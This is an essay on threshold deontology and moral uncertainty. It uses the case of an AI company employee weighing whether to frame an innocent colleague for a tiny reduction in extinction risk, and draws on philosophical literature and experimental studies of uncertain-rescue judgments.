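# Moral constraints under uncertainty: breaking a rule for a slim chance of averting AI catastrophe

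## Moral constraints, thresholds and the choice in question

Deontologists believe that certain kinds of act, such as killing, framing or deceiving an innocent person, are wrong even when they would make the world better overall. Threshold deontologists, whom some philosophers call moderate deontologists, agree, but think that such acts become permissible when the consequences of refraining are bad enough. Philosophers developed this view using examples with known outcomes, such as killing one person to save a thousand others who would otherwise die. Real choices about catastrophe seldom have such certain outcomes. A person who fears that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity may be able to shift the odds only slightly, and it is not obvious what a threshold stated in lives implies for an act that will almost certainly save nobody.

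### The forged-evidence case

Suppose an employee of an AI company has good evidence that a model the company is building could cause human extinction. The employee could forge evidence that would get the colleague leading the work convicted of a crime. The conviction would delay the model long enough to lower the probability of extinction by a small amount, δ. The employee knows that the colleague has committed no crime and that the forgery will work, and has no honest way of getting the same delay.

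About 8.2 billion people are alive. Suppose δ is one in 100 million. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, so the forgery lowers expected deaths by 8.2 billion × 1/100,000,000 = 82. Suppose also that the harm threshold, the amount of averted harm at which the constraint against framing no longer holds, is 1,000 lives.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured δ for an act of this kind, the 1,000 is stipulated, and the count leaves out everyone not yet born. The example depends on 1,000 lying between the 82 lives the employee saves in expectation and the 8.2 billion the forgery would save if it averted the catastrophe.

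### What a constraint is

A constraint is a moral bar on doing a certain kind of act, even when doing it would prevent more acts of the same kind. This distinguishes it from a strong reason to minimise harm. Suppose a gang plans to frame five other innocent people and will drop the plan if the employee frames the colleague. If the employee merely thinks that framing is very bad, they will forge the evidence, because five framings are worse than one no matter how much weight each framing gets. If they accept a constraint against framing, they will refuse, because the rule applies to what they do and not to the total number of framings. Nagel's *War and Massacre* describes this as a contrast between utilitarians, who give primacy to what will happen, and absolutists, who give primacy to what one is doing.

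The main evidence for constraints is how people judge cases. In one case, a surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If only outcomes mattered and the choice had no other effects, the surgeon should kill the healthy patient, but hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Michael Moore count the ability to explain such reactions among deontology's chief strengths.

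Moral constraints raise an old puzzle. A constraint against framing innocent people forbids framing one person even to prevent five others from being framed, yet five framings are surely worse than one. Some deontologists answer that wrongs done to different people do not add up, because no single person suffers the total. But the same reasoning implies that five deaths are no worse than one, and that nobody has a reason to steer a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Threshold deontologists cannot use this answer, because a threshold of 1,000 lives makes sense only if lives add up.

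Deontologists also disagree about what a constraint covers. Some think it covers harm that a person intends, others harm that a person causes, and others only harm that a person both intends and causes. These differences matter little in the forged-evidence case, because the employee intends the conviction as a means to the delay and causes it by deceiving a court.

### Absolutism

Absolutists hold that some constraints may never be broken, whatever the consequences. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", which applies literally in a case about extinction. The twentieth-century British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder. According to Plough's *The Problem with Nuclear Deterrence*, Anscombe meant that a decent person does not consider murder an option at all, not merely that it weighs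 heavily against an act.

Absolutists have two reasons for their view. The first is that if enough good can justify any act, no act is off limits in principle, and what people will do to others depends on how frightening a story they believe. The second concerns the victim's standing. Alexander objects that on a threshold view, the people whose sacrifice would save the endangered become expendable resources once the numbers are high enough. An absolutist can tell the colleague that no number of lives would justify sending an innocent person to prison.

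Absolutism has implications that are hard to accept when the numbers are large and the outcome is certain. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, describes a series of nuclear devices about to kill every inhabitant from Washington to Boston. Janik can stop them only with a detonator that someone has placed inside an innocent bystander, and removing it would kill the bystander. An absolutist has to say that Janik must let millions die, which many philosophers treat as a refutation of absolutism.

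### Threshold deontology

Threshold deontologists want to keep the verdict about the surgeon and change the one about Janik. The political philosopher Robert Nozick called cases like Janik's "moral catastrophes". The best-known defence of a threshold is in Moore (1989). *Torture and the Balance of Evils* asks whether an Israeli state commission was right to largely defend the methods that the country's General Security Service used to interrogate terrorist suspects. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) restates Moore's position as follows. One may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others from the same fate, even if doing so would have better consequences overall. When the number at risk becomes large enough, one may, and perhaps must. Averting horrors counts towards the threshold more readily than improving the lives of people who are already comfortable.

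Moore set the threshold very high, and thought that almost all, perhaps all, of the decisions real interrogators face fall below it. So a threshold deontologist and an absolutist will nearly always act alike in everyday life, and will disagree only about catastrophes.

Some threshold deontologists hold that every constraint gives way at the same level of awfulness. Others use a sliding scale, on which worse wrongs have higher thresholds, so killing takes more to justify than lying. The threshold of 1,000 lives in the forged-evidence case is for framing someone for a crime, so on a sliding scale the threshold for killing the colleague would presumably be higher.

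One question is whether a view with a threshold is still deontology. The economist Amartya Sen observed that anyone who uses a threshold is comparing consequences, with the breach of the constraint counted as one bad consequence among others. Moore replied that the wrongness of an act is not a quantity of badness in the world that a person could reduce by preventing similar acts elsewhere. The case of the gang shows the difference below the threshold. Johnson argues that above the threshold the constraint still applies, even though breaking it is right. Suppose Janik kills one person to save 10,001, while a rich woman saves 10,000 by giving away a million dollars she will not miss. Both do what they should, and the net gain is the same. The donor may be cheerful about it, but if Janik were cheerful we would think something was wrong with him, because he owes the dead bystander a kind of remorse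 that the donor owes to nobody. That seems right, but knowing how Janik should feel afterwards does not help us locate the threshold.

### Is any threshold arbitrary?

The hardest thing to say has turned out to be where the threshold lies. Alexander has asked whether the threshold for killing is 2 lives, 20, 200 or 2,000, and why. A fixed number also has odd effects in cases just below it. If 999 people are in danger and the threshold is 1,000, a rescuer could apparently make the killing permissible by dragging one more person into danger, who will then be saved with the rest.

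Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, gave the objection its most careful form. Terrorists threaten to kill hostages unless you murder someone. Call murdering one to save one Act 1, murdering one to save two Act 2, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks Act 1 wrong and Act 400 right, and so seems committed to all of the following:

1. At some number the act stops being wrong and becomes right.
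2. Nobody can specify that number except arbitrarily.
3. The number marks the line between right and wrong.
4. The line between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

These cannot all be true. Ellis supports the second by arguing that the two considerations have no common measure. Murder is supposed to be wrong in itself, regardless of any goal, while the case for committing it rests entirely on the goal of preventing deaths. People can disagree about how much speeding is justified to get a heart patient to hospital and still know what they are arguing about, because speed limits and the excuse for breaking them both concern protecting life and limb. People arguing about Act 27 have no such shared measure, so they do not know what they are arguing about.

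One answer is that a wise person simply judges where the line falls. Ellis reasonably dismisses this as bluff, since judgement needs a basis and the objection is that there is none. Another answer is that an exact threshold exists but nobody can find it. That is coherent, but it is hard to imagine a further fact about 27 hostages that would settle whether they are enough to meet the threshold.

The most common reply is that a threshold can be vague without being arbitrary. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are plainly bald. Similarly, Act 1 could be plainly wrong and Act 400 plainly right with no sharp line between them. Schoenfield (2016) gives this reply some support in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*. In Schoenfield's example, amputating one person's arm is wrong as a way to save one life and permissible as a way to save a billion, with borderline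 cases in between. Schoenfield argues that if moral facts hold independently of what anyone thinks, this vagueness lies in morality itself and not in our words or our ignorance. In that case, the exact threshold that Ellis and Alexander demand may not exist.

This rules out the first proposition on Ellis's list, but the worry behind it remains. Ellis anticipated the reply, and argued that placing the change somewhere between 50 and 60 is no less arbitrary than placing it at 57, even if the edges of the range are blurred. Wide agreement about what counts as red fixes roughly where red shades into orange, but agreement cannot fix a moral threshold in this way, because a person must be able to conclude that everyone else is mistaken. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) also rejects the appeal to vagueness, on the parallel question of how much of some capacity a being needs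 before it matters morally. It proposes instead that crossing the threshold brings only a moderate change in status, which makes the threshold's exact position matter less.

Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, responds directly to Ellis by treating a threshold as a range. One must respect the constraint below the range, may either respect or break it within the range, and must break it above the range. Ordinary moral intuitions, pooled democratically, determine where the range lies, and it covers the cases where people's intuitions are unclear. This is a plausible description of how people think, but a weaker answer to Ellis, who objected that agreement without a reason would be a mystery and not a justification. Still, deontologists base the constraint itself on intuitions about cases like the surgeon's, and it would be strange to trust those intuitions about whether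 there is a constraint but ignore them completely about how strong it is.

Ellis suggested treating morality more like law, rather than returning to absolutism or adopting consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. Legislators work out a sensible range from the purpose of a rule and then pick a point inside it, as they do with speed limits.

If the forgery were certain to save 8.2 billion people, it would pass every threshold anyone has proposed many times over, and the dispute about where the threshold lies would make no difference. The dispute matters when δ is tiny. At a δ of one in 100 million, the forgery saves 82 expected lives. That is above the fifty deaths Nagel gave as an example of an evil large enough to override the prohibition on murder, within Cook's illustrative range of 50 to 100, and far below 1,000. If expected lives are what count, whether the employee may commit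 the forgery depends on the exact threshold, which nobody knows how to justify. Nagel would probably have rejected this use of his example, because he required the considerations in favour of breaking a restriction to be "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain".

### What the employee ought to do, and what would turn out best

Nagel's phrase "extremely certain" raises a distinction that is hard to see in the standard examples. The philosopher Frank Jackson drew it in 1991 with a case about a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will almost certainly relieve the condition without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which.

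In one sense Jill ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure, since that would turn out best. Philosophers call this the fact-relative "ought". It is no use to Jill, and we would blame her for gambling on B even if she got lucky. In the sense that can guide her she ought to prescribe A. This is the evidence-relative "ought": what a person ought to do given the evidence they have. (A belief-relative "ought" goes by what the person actually believes, well founded or not.)

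The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* puts numbers on the case. Let a complete cure be worth +100, a partial cure +90 and death −100, and let B and C be equally likely to be the cure. The expected value of an act is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up:

- Drug A: 90
- Drug B: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0
- Drug C: the same, 0

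So A comes out far ahead, even though it is the only drug Jill knows is not the best. If she followed a rule of doing whatever is most likely to turn out best, she would choose B or C, and half the time she would kill the patient.

The same point applies to the forgery. If the delay can only help, then in 99,999,999 cases out of 100 million the colleague goes to prison and the forgery makes no difference to whether humanity survives. The forgery is therefore almost certainly wrong in the fact-relative sense. That does not settle whether it is wrong in the sense that can guide the employee, just as Jill's certainty that A is not the best drug does not mean she should avoid it. Whether the forgery is wrong in that second sense also depends on how much is at stake in the unlikely case.

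Jackson's example cannot show how it matters, because no option in the example breaks a constraint and only the patient's own good is at stake. Lazar points out in *Duty and Doubt* that deontologists need not object to the arithmetic itself. The numbers only measure how strongly the reasons favour an outcome, and the description of an outcome can include the fact that someone was framed to bring it about. But Lazar also says that deontologists have no systematic account of how to decide under doubt, and that they can hardly use the most common argument for maximising expected value, which is that it gives better results in the long run.

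The difference between belief and evidence matters for one argument against thresholds. In *Deontology and the Spanish Inquisition*, Pruss (2022) considers inquisitors who tortured heretics for the good of the heretics' souls. They believed that heretics were bound for eternal misery and that torture had a significant chance of saving them from it. Pruss argues that if those beliefs had been true, a threshold deontologist would have to call the torture right. He adds the premise that nobody deserves moral criticism for an act that would be right if their non-moral beliefs were correct. Since the inquisitors plainly do deserve criticism, he concludes that threshold deontology is false.

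The obvious reply is to reject the premise and judge the inquisitors by their evidence, which did not support what they believed. This answers the inquisitors' case but helps less with the employee, whose evidence we have stipulated is good. In real life, people who are wrong about enormous stakes usually think their evidence is good too.

### Two different uncertainties

So far the employee has been unsure only whether the forgery will help. People can also be unsure whether they are breaking a constraint at all. Someone facing an attacker may not know whether the attacker is malicious or has made an innocent mistake, and on many views that determines whether shooting is self-defence or a wrongful killing. Someone who half remembers a promise may not know whether they are breaking it. Even driving a friend to the airport carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. The chance of violation,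 p, is the probability that an act breaks a constraint. It is separate from δ, the amount by which the act lowers the probability of catastrophe.

| Act | p | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a friend to the airport | tiny | no catastrophe to avert |
| Killing the bystander to reach the detonator | 1 | 1 |
| Reporting the colleague on real but inconclusive evidence | the probability that the colleague is innocent and gets convicted | one in 100 million |
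| Forging evidence against the colleague | 1 | one in 100 million |

A smaller p makes an act easier to justify, which is why driving to the airport is permissible, while a smaller δ weakens the reason for acting. The two are easy to confuse because a person may describe either as "only a small chance". A deontologist may well want a risk threshold, a value of p above which an act is forbidden, though such thresholds lead to their own paradoxes when several risky acts are combined. No threshold short of certainty would permit the employee's forgery, because the colleague is innocent and the forgery will work, so p is 1. Only the benefit is uncertain, and the remaining question is whether to compare 1,000 lives with the 8.2 billion who might be saved, the 82 saved in expectation, or neither.

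## Whether the threshold counts actual or expected harm

Philosophers who defend thresholds rarely say what a threshold measures when the outcome is uncertain, and their wording supports different answers. Cook, in *Deontologists Can Be Moderate*, allows a person to break a constraint only when doing so "prevents the occurrence of sufficiently bad consequences". Taken literally, this refers to harm the act actually prevents. Alexander writes of the number of people who "can be saved" and, one sentence later, of the number of "lives at risk". These numbers are the same when rescue is certain, but they differ greatly in the forged-evidence case.

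With a harm threshold of 1,000 lives, the view could mean at least four things:

- **Actual harm.** The employee may forge the evidence if the forgery in fact averts at least 1,000 deaths.
- **Expected harm.** The employee may forge it if the deaths averted, multiplied by the probability of averting them, come to at least 1,000.
- **Minimum chance.** The employee may forge it if success would avert at least 1,000 deaths and the chance of success reaches some minimum, such as 1%.
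- **Stakes alone.** The employee may forge it if the threatened catastrophe would kill at least 1,000 people and the forgery has any chance at all of averting it.

The readings agree when δ is 1 and come apart as it shrinks:

| δ | Expected lives saved | Actual harm | Expected harm | Minimum chance (1%) | Stakes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 billion | permits | permits | permits | permits |
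| 1 in 10 | 820 million | permits only if it works | permits | permits | permits |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,200 | permits only if it works | permits | forbids | permits |
| 1 in 100 million | 82 | permits only if it works | forbids | forbids | permits |

### Actual harm

The case for counting actual harm starts with the colleague. Suppose the colleague goes to prison and the model turns out to have been harmless. The employee can say that the evidence pointed to danger, but the forgery saved no one. If breaking a constraint is justified by saving people, then the forgery was unjustified, and the colleague has a grievance that the employee cannot answer by citing probabilities.

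But the employee has to decide beforehand, when they can't know whether the forgery will save anyone. Knowing the outcome would hardly help either. Suppose δ is one in 100 million and the risk of extinction was 10% without the forgery. If humanity survives, the chance that the forgery was the reason is only about one in 90 million, so the employee might never learn whether they had been justified.

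Telling the employee to go ahead whenever the forgery is more likely than not to turn out right would not make this reading a good guide. That rule would forbid a forgery with a 49% chance of saving everyone, or about 4 billion expected lives, and it would have Jackson's doctor gamble on drug B. Actual harm may well matter to what the employee owes the colleague afterwards, but the employee cannot use it to decide what to do.

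### Expected harm

The obvious way to include probabilities is to count expected harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating a constraint against killing that stops applying at 1,000 lives as if one killing were 1,000 times as bad as letting one person die. Treated the same way, the forgery is as bad as letting 1,000 people die and saves an expected 82 lives, so the employee may not commit it. The threshold is where 8.2 billion × δ = 1,000, which makes δ about one in 8.2 million. The constraint therefore still applies at one in 9 million, where the expected saving is 911 lives, but not at one in 8 million, where it is 1,025.

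This reading has the strength of taking every endangered person into account. The forgery lowers the risk of death for each of 8.2 billion people by one in 100 million. A safety measure that lowered everyone's separate risk of a fatal accident by the same amount would save about 82 people, and nobody would say it had no benefit. Threshold deontologists already accept that lives add up, and it would be strange to add up lives but ignore chances of saving them. Also, on this reading, a tiny change in the odds matters a great deal only right at the threshold.

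But the comparison with the safety measure also casts doubt on this reading. The safety measure is virtually certain to save someone, while the forgery will save everyone or, far more probably, no one, even though expected harm is the same in both cases. If δ is one in 8 million, then on this reading, the employee may send an innocent colleague to prison for a one in 8 million chance of achieving anything. People who believe in constraints because of what they owe to the victim could reasonably think that the employee owes it to the colleague not to do this without a better chance of success.

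The threshold is also hard to apply in practice. The verdict changes if δ is about twelve times larger than one in 100 million, and nobody can estimate the effect of delaying a model on the odds of extinction to within a factor of twelve. An honest employee would often have to conclude that they do not know which side of the threshold they are on. Far smaller values of δ would be sufficient if people not yet born were counted, and the calculation also changes if many employees each forge something.

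### A minimum chance of success

Nagel's requirement that the case for breaking a restriction be "extremely certain" suggests a separate minimum for probability, which he would presumably have set close to 1. Even a minimum as lenient as one in 1,000 would rule out the forgery when δ is one in 100 million, no matter how many lives are at stake.

On the expected-harm reading, an employee who falls short of the threshold can easily get over it by describing a bigger catastrophe. The main attraction of requiring a minimum chance of averting the catastrophe is that the employee must then show that sending the colleague to prison has a real prospect of helping. Writers on the ethics of war impose a similar condition when they require a reasonable chance of success.

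Setting a minimum probability leads to a strange ranking of cases. If the minimum is 1%, the employee may frame the colleague for a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, which is 10 lives in expectation, but not for a 0.9% chance of saving all 8.2 billion, which is about 74 million. A defender can avoid the first verdict by also requiring that expected harm reach 1,000 deaths, but the second verdict remains and is hard to believe.

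*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) lists four problems with a broader rule, on which people ignore any possibility whose probability is too low. One is that the rule's advice depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the forgery has a 1.6% chance of averting extinction, made up of two ways it might help, each with a 0.8% chance. Someone who treats these as one possibility will count it, but someone who treats them as two will ignore both. The minimum-chance reading can avoid this problem by specifying in advance that the total chance of averting at least 1,000 deaths must reach 1%.

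Two other problems are harder to avoid. Barrington points out that people who ignore remote possibilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same odds. Likewise, with a minimum of 1%, the employee gets the same answer whether δ is one in 200 or one in 100 million, and whether 1,000 people are in danger or everyone is. The last problem Barrington raises is that leaving out a possibility distorts the value of every act it bears on. The minimum-chance reading does better here than the broader rule, because it limits only acts that break a constraint. An employee who may not forge evidence for a one in 100 million chance of preventing extinction may still spend a year writing to regulators for the same chance.

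### The stakes alone

Read strictly, Alexander's phrase "lives at risk" leaves out probability. This reading has some merit. Philosophers mostly introduced thresholds with emergencies in mind, and *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, collects some of their phrases, including Michael Walzer's "supreme emergency" and Moore's "extraordinary harms". If ordinary rules lapse in an emergency, perhaps all that matters is whether there is one. The employee would then not have to attempt the hopeless task of estimating δ. People also seem to think this way about rescue. A team will keep digging after an earthquake when the odds are very poor, and nobody asks the team to estimate those odds.

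Digging does not break a constraint, though, and this reading puts almost no limits on acts that do. Suppose the employee could frame the company's receptionist instead. The arrest would disrupt the office for a morning, and that delay would presumably lower the odds of extinction slightly. If only the stakes matter, that is enough to lift the constraint against framing the receptionist. The emergency would also be permanent, because other threats, such as an asteroid, could kill everyone too. The constraint would then lapse for anyone whose false accusation might bring in more money for telescopes to detect asteroids. No threshold deontologist seems to want this result.

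Expected harm and a minimum chance are therefore the serious candidates for guiding the employee. With a minimum of 1%, they agree at one in 100 million but disagree about every δ between one in 8.2 million and one in 100. That range is wide, and most of the chances a single person might have of preventing extinction probably fall within or below it.

### The ticking bomb

The debate about torture shows how easily a vivid example can hide the choice between actual and expected harm. Scheppele (2010), in *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"*, describes the story that discussions of torture often start with. A terrorist has planted a nuclear bomb that will go off in Manhattan within hours. You have captured him, and torturing him will reveal how to defuse it and save millions of people.

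In the story, it is certain that there is a bomb, that the prisoner will tell the truth in time and that somebody will then defuse it. So the number of people in danger, the number saved in expectation and the number actually saved are the same, and the chance of success passes any minimum. If millions of lives are enough to reach the threshold, all four readings permit the torture. Someone who agrees that the torture is permissible has therefore accepted that there is a threshold, but not any particular view of what it measures.

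The readings give different verdicts once some of the guarantees are removed. Suppose the prisoner is certainly guilty and the bomb would kill a million people, but he has only a 10% chance of telling the truth in time, and the bomb squad then has a one in eight chance of reaching the bomb and disarming it. These numbers are invented, but they are not especially pessimistic. The chance that torture saves the city is one in 80, and the expected saving is 12,500 lives. With a threshold of 1,000 lives, the expected-harm reading permits the torture. A reading that requires at least a 5% chance of success forbids it. A reading that counts only the stakes permits it, and would still permit it if the chance were one in a billion.

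The philosopher Henry Shue, who has argued against relying on such examples, remarked that "artificial cases make bad ethics". Luban (2008), in *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb*, distinguishes four interpretations of this remark. He finds most compelling the interpretation that some acts ought to remain unthinkable and that making them thinkable is dangerous. On this view, the ticking-bomb story does harm by presenting a cartoon as reality and turning a moral choice into a brain-teaser. Luban's point is close to Anscombe's, and it would count against the employee as soon as they began working out δ.

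Agreement about the guaranteed case tells us little about uncertain ones. *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (Luban 2005) reports two findings from the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. When the lawyer Alan Dershowitz asked audiences whether they would support non-lethal torture in a ticking-bomb case, almost everyone raised a hand. In a survey published that November, 32% of Americans favoured torturing terror suspects. The comparison is rough, since one result comes from a show of hands and the other from a survey of different people. Still, we would expect a gap this large if much of the support in the ticking-bomb case depended on its guarantees.

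Some opponents of torture accept the example rather than deny that a threshold exists. McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, argues that the case against torture cannot plausibly be absolutist. Steinhoff (2006), in *Torture*, defends torture in much less dramatic cases than the nuclear one. His defense does not imply that thresholds are generally low, because the prisoner in the standard story is responsible for the danger he is tortured to avert. A low threshold for torturing a bomber would not imply a low threshold for framing the colleague, who has committed no crime.

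People may also not believe the guarantees. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 968 participants. People replaced the stated outcome with their own estimate of how likely it was, even when they were told it would happen, and these estimates influenced their moral judgments. So someone who refuses to torture the bomber may have a very high threshold, or may not believe that torture would work.

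### Ratios and differences

A threshold of 1,000 lives is also ambiguous. It could be a ratio, with 1,000 people saved for every person harmed, or a difference, with 1,000 more people saved than harmed. The two are almost the same when there is one victim. But suppose the employee had to frame ten colleagues, and we counted each conviction as one life lost, which overstates the harm. A ratio threshold would then require saving 10,000 lives, while a difference threshold would require saving only 1,010.

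Nelkin and colleagues offer an argument for ratio thresholds. Killing 100 people to save 200 seems equivalent to 100 separate trades of one life for two. If each trade would be wrong, it would be odd for all of them together to be right. Yet difference thresholds can forbid each trade and permit them all together. This is especially hard to accept in large cases, since killing a million people to save 1,001,000 meets a difference threshold of 1,000 even though almost as many people die as are saved.

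Zamir and Medina (2010), in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, propose writing constraints as mathematical threshold functions so that economists can include them in their models. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, replies that no linear rule fits our judgments. We might think that killing ten innocent people is justified only if it saves ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The same ratio would forbid using an atomic bomb that killed 10 million people and saved the entire human race, then 7 billion, because that is only 700 to 1. Wonnell finds that prohibition quite inappropriate.

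Wonnell's example is a good one, but it both raises the numbers and turns the disaster into extinction, which many people think is worse than the sum of the deaths it involves. To test whether the ratio is the problem, we would have to imagine a case where extinction is not at stake, such as a human race of 100 billion in which the bomb kills 10 million and saves 7 billion. If the bomb then seems harder to justify, Wonnell's case shows that counting current deaths leaves out part of what is bad about extinction, and ratios may be fine.

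Both kinds of threshold have a version for uncertain outcomes. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, define them as follows, where N is a number of people and P is the probability that they are saved or killed:

- Expected ratio = (N saved × P saved) / (N killed × P killed)
- Expected difference = (N saved × P saved) − (N killed × P killed)

If we again count the conviction as one life, the forgery has an expected ratio of 82 and an expected difference of 81. Both are well below 1,000, so the employee does not need to choose between the two measures.

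### How people judge uncertain rescues

Ryazanov and Wang, working with Dana Nelkin, Craig McKenzie and Samuel Rickless at the University of California San Diego, tested which of these quantities people's judgments follow. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded those who failed an attention check. Each participant rated one plan from −5 (very confident that the person should not carry it out) to 5 (very confident that he should).

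In the first study, 110 people read about Harry, who can save a group from a terrorist attack only through a plan that kills bystanders or puts one at risk. The researchers counted any rating above zero as support for the plan.

| Harry's plan | Expected ratio | Mean rating | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 to save 100 | 1.01 | −2.23 | 27% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 2 | 0.11 | 48% |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | 100 | 2.20 | 80% |
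| 2% chance of killing 1, to save 2 | 100 | 2.04 | 82% |

Support for the three plans that are certain to kill tripled as the ratio rose. If the public were a mixture of strict consequentialists, who would approve of every plan in the table, and absolutists, who would reject those three, each of the three would get about the same support. The increase suggests that many people have some kind of threshold. Their thresholds also seem far lower than the catastrophes philosophers usually discuss, since about half of the participants would kill one person to save two.

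The second study kept the ratio of lives saved to lives lost at two and varied the difference between them. In one version, 135 people judged Harry's plan to kill 1 to save 2, 10 to save 20, or 100 to save 200. The mean ratings were −0.16, 0.00 and 0.27, with no significant difference between them. A second version told a more detailed story, in which someone has accidentally fired a missile at a house and Bob can destroy the missile with a rocket whose explosion will kill people in a field below. Among 129 people, the mean ratings for the same three pairs were 2.00, 2.30 and 1.85. People liked the plan better in the concrete story, but the difference in lives again had no visible effect. A small effect is still possible, because the samples were large enough to detect only a fairly big one.

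The third study made the harm uncertain. Bob's rocket was sure to save the people in the house, but had a chance of between 1% and 100% of killing the people in the field. As the chance fell, the number of people in the field rose, so that the expected number killed stayed the same. The 616 participants were more willing to fire the rocket when the ratio of people saved to expected deaths was higher: 72% would fire at a ratio of 1.25, 74% at 2 and 88% at 5. The probability of harm made no significant difference. To save five people, 86% would kill one person for certain, and 92% would accept a 1% chance of killing a hundred.

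The fourth study reversed this by making the rocket certain to kill and giving the missile only some chance of hitting the people in its path. The study again kept the expected ratio fixed, so a missile with a 1% chance of hitting threatened a hundred times as many people as one that was certain to hit. This time probability strongly affected the choices of the 603 participants. The table gives the share who would fire the rocket.

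| Killed for certain | Expected number saved | 1% chance | 10% | 20% | 50% | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 27% | 51% | 66% | 45% | 72% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 62% | 62% | 80% | 87% |
| 1 | 5 | 44% | 67% | 70% | 78% | 93% |

Across the three rows combined, support fell from 84% when the missile was certain to hit to 40% when it had a 1% chance of hitting, and the mean rating fell from 2.62 to −0.41. People were less willing to kill for a small chance of saving many than for the certainty of saving a few, even though the expected number saved was the same.

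Ryazanov and colleagues estimate that people would accept about half as much expected good in exchange for certainty. Some of their figures suggest a steeper discount. Killing four people to save five for certain got a mean rating of 2.00, while killing one person for an uncertain rescue worth five expected lives got between −0.33 and 1.70, depending on the odds. The uncertain plan was rated lower at every level of uncertainty, even though it saved four times as many expected lives per person killed.

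These results count against the stakes-alone reading as an account of what people think. In the top row, support falls from 72% to 27% as the number of people in danger rises from 5 to 500 and the missile becomes less likely to hit. The results also count against the expected-harm reading, which predicts that support will stay the same across the row. The minimum-chance reading predicts a sudden drop, but the decline looks more gradual. However, each participant saw only one scenario, so a gradual average could come from many people who each have a sharp minimum at a different probability.

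Two features of the missile story limit what we can infer from it about the forgery. First, the people in the field die as a side effect of the explosion, whereas the employee intends the colleague's conviction, and people might demand better odds for intended harm. Second, the uncertainty in the fourth study was about the missile, while the rocket always worked, so people who refused to fire may have thought the danger would probably come to nothing. For the employee, extinction could be quite likely, but the delay will almost certainly not prevent it.

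In the first of seven experiments in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked whether a character named Harry should kill one bystander to lower eight people's risk of death by 25 percentage points. In one version the risk fell from 25% to zero, so the danger was doubtful but the plan removed it. In another it fell from 100% to 75%, so the danger was certain but the plan would probably fail. The mean ratings were 0.35 and 0.81, and the researchers found no significant effect of the starting level of risk. At least for changes of this size, people seem not to care much whether a rescue is uncertain because the danger may be unreal or because the plan may not work.

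The same experiments complicate the finding about harm, because people did not simply multiply the number of deaths by their probability there either. Harry could also save two people by raising the risk to four bystanders by 25 percentage points. The mean rating was 1.55 when the risk rose from zero to 25% and −0.55 when it rose from 75% to 100%, although both increases added one expected death. In a second experiment, with 329 people, the final level of risk mattered but the size of the increase did not.

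Further work by the team supports the same conclusion. Nelkin and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants judged two plans for saving two people, one certain to kill a bystander and one with a 25% chance of killing four. People rated the plans almost identically when they saw only one of them. When they saw both, they preferred the plan with a 25% chance of killing four. When the uncertainty was about how many people would be rescued, they preferred certainty whether they saw one plan or both.

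### Why uncertain rescues count for less

Prospect theory, the leading descriptive account of how people choose under risk, can explain part of this. According to the theory, people prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same expected value, and prefer a gamble to a sure loss. If saving people feels like a gain, this would explain the aversion to uncertain rescue. But the theory also predicts that people will prefer risky harm to certain harm, and the third study found no such preference.

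Nelkin and colleagues suggest a moral explanation. The duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save, and people have some freedom in how they help others. No one has a duty to spread small chances of survival over a large group, so a person may reasonably insist on a definite rescue before killing someone. This would explain the direction of the effect, but the team offer it as a hypothesis, and it does not specify how steep the discount should be.

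If people distrust uncertain rescues because they think someone who is certain to be harmed deserves a solid justification, their judgments support something like a minimum chance of success. But if their distrust comes from the same caution that makes them turn down a fair bet, their judgments are much weaker evidence about what the employee may do. The experiments do not establish which explanation is right.

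Some researchers doubt that answers to such dilemmas reveal moral principles. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that it is misleading to interpret ordinary people's answers as utilitarian or deontological, even when the two theories favor different options. *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* likewise attributes such decisions to psychological mechanisms, including emotional reactions to harm and the wish to make a good impression. Ryazanov and colleagues say that their data are consistent with threshold deontology but do not show that it causes people's judgments.

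They also say that a majority's approval of an act does not make it permissible. The approval is relevant because of reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. This method also allows us to discard a judgment that does not survive reflection or a good explanation of its origin. No independent team seems to have repeated the 2023 experiments.

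The numbers in the 2023 experiments also differ greatly from the employee's. The smallest chance was 1%, which is a million times larger than a δ of one in 100 million, and the largest group in danger was 500 people.

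## When it is uncertain whether an act breaks a constraint

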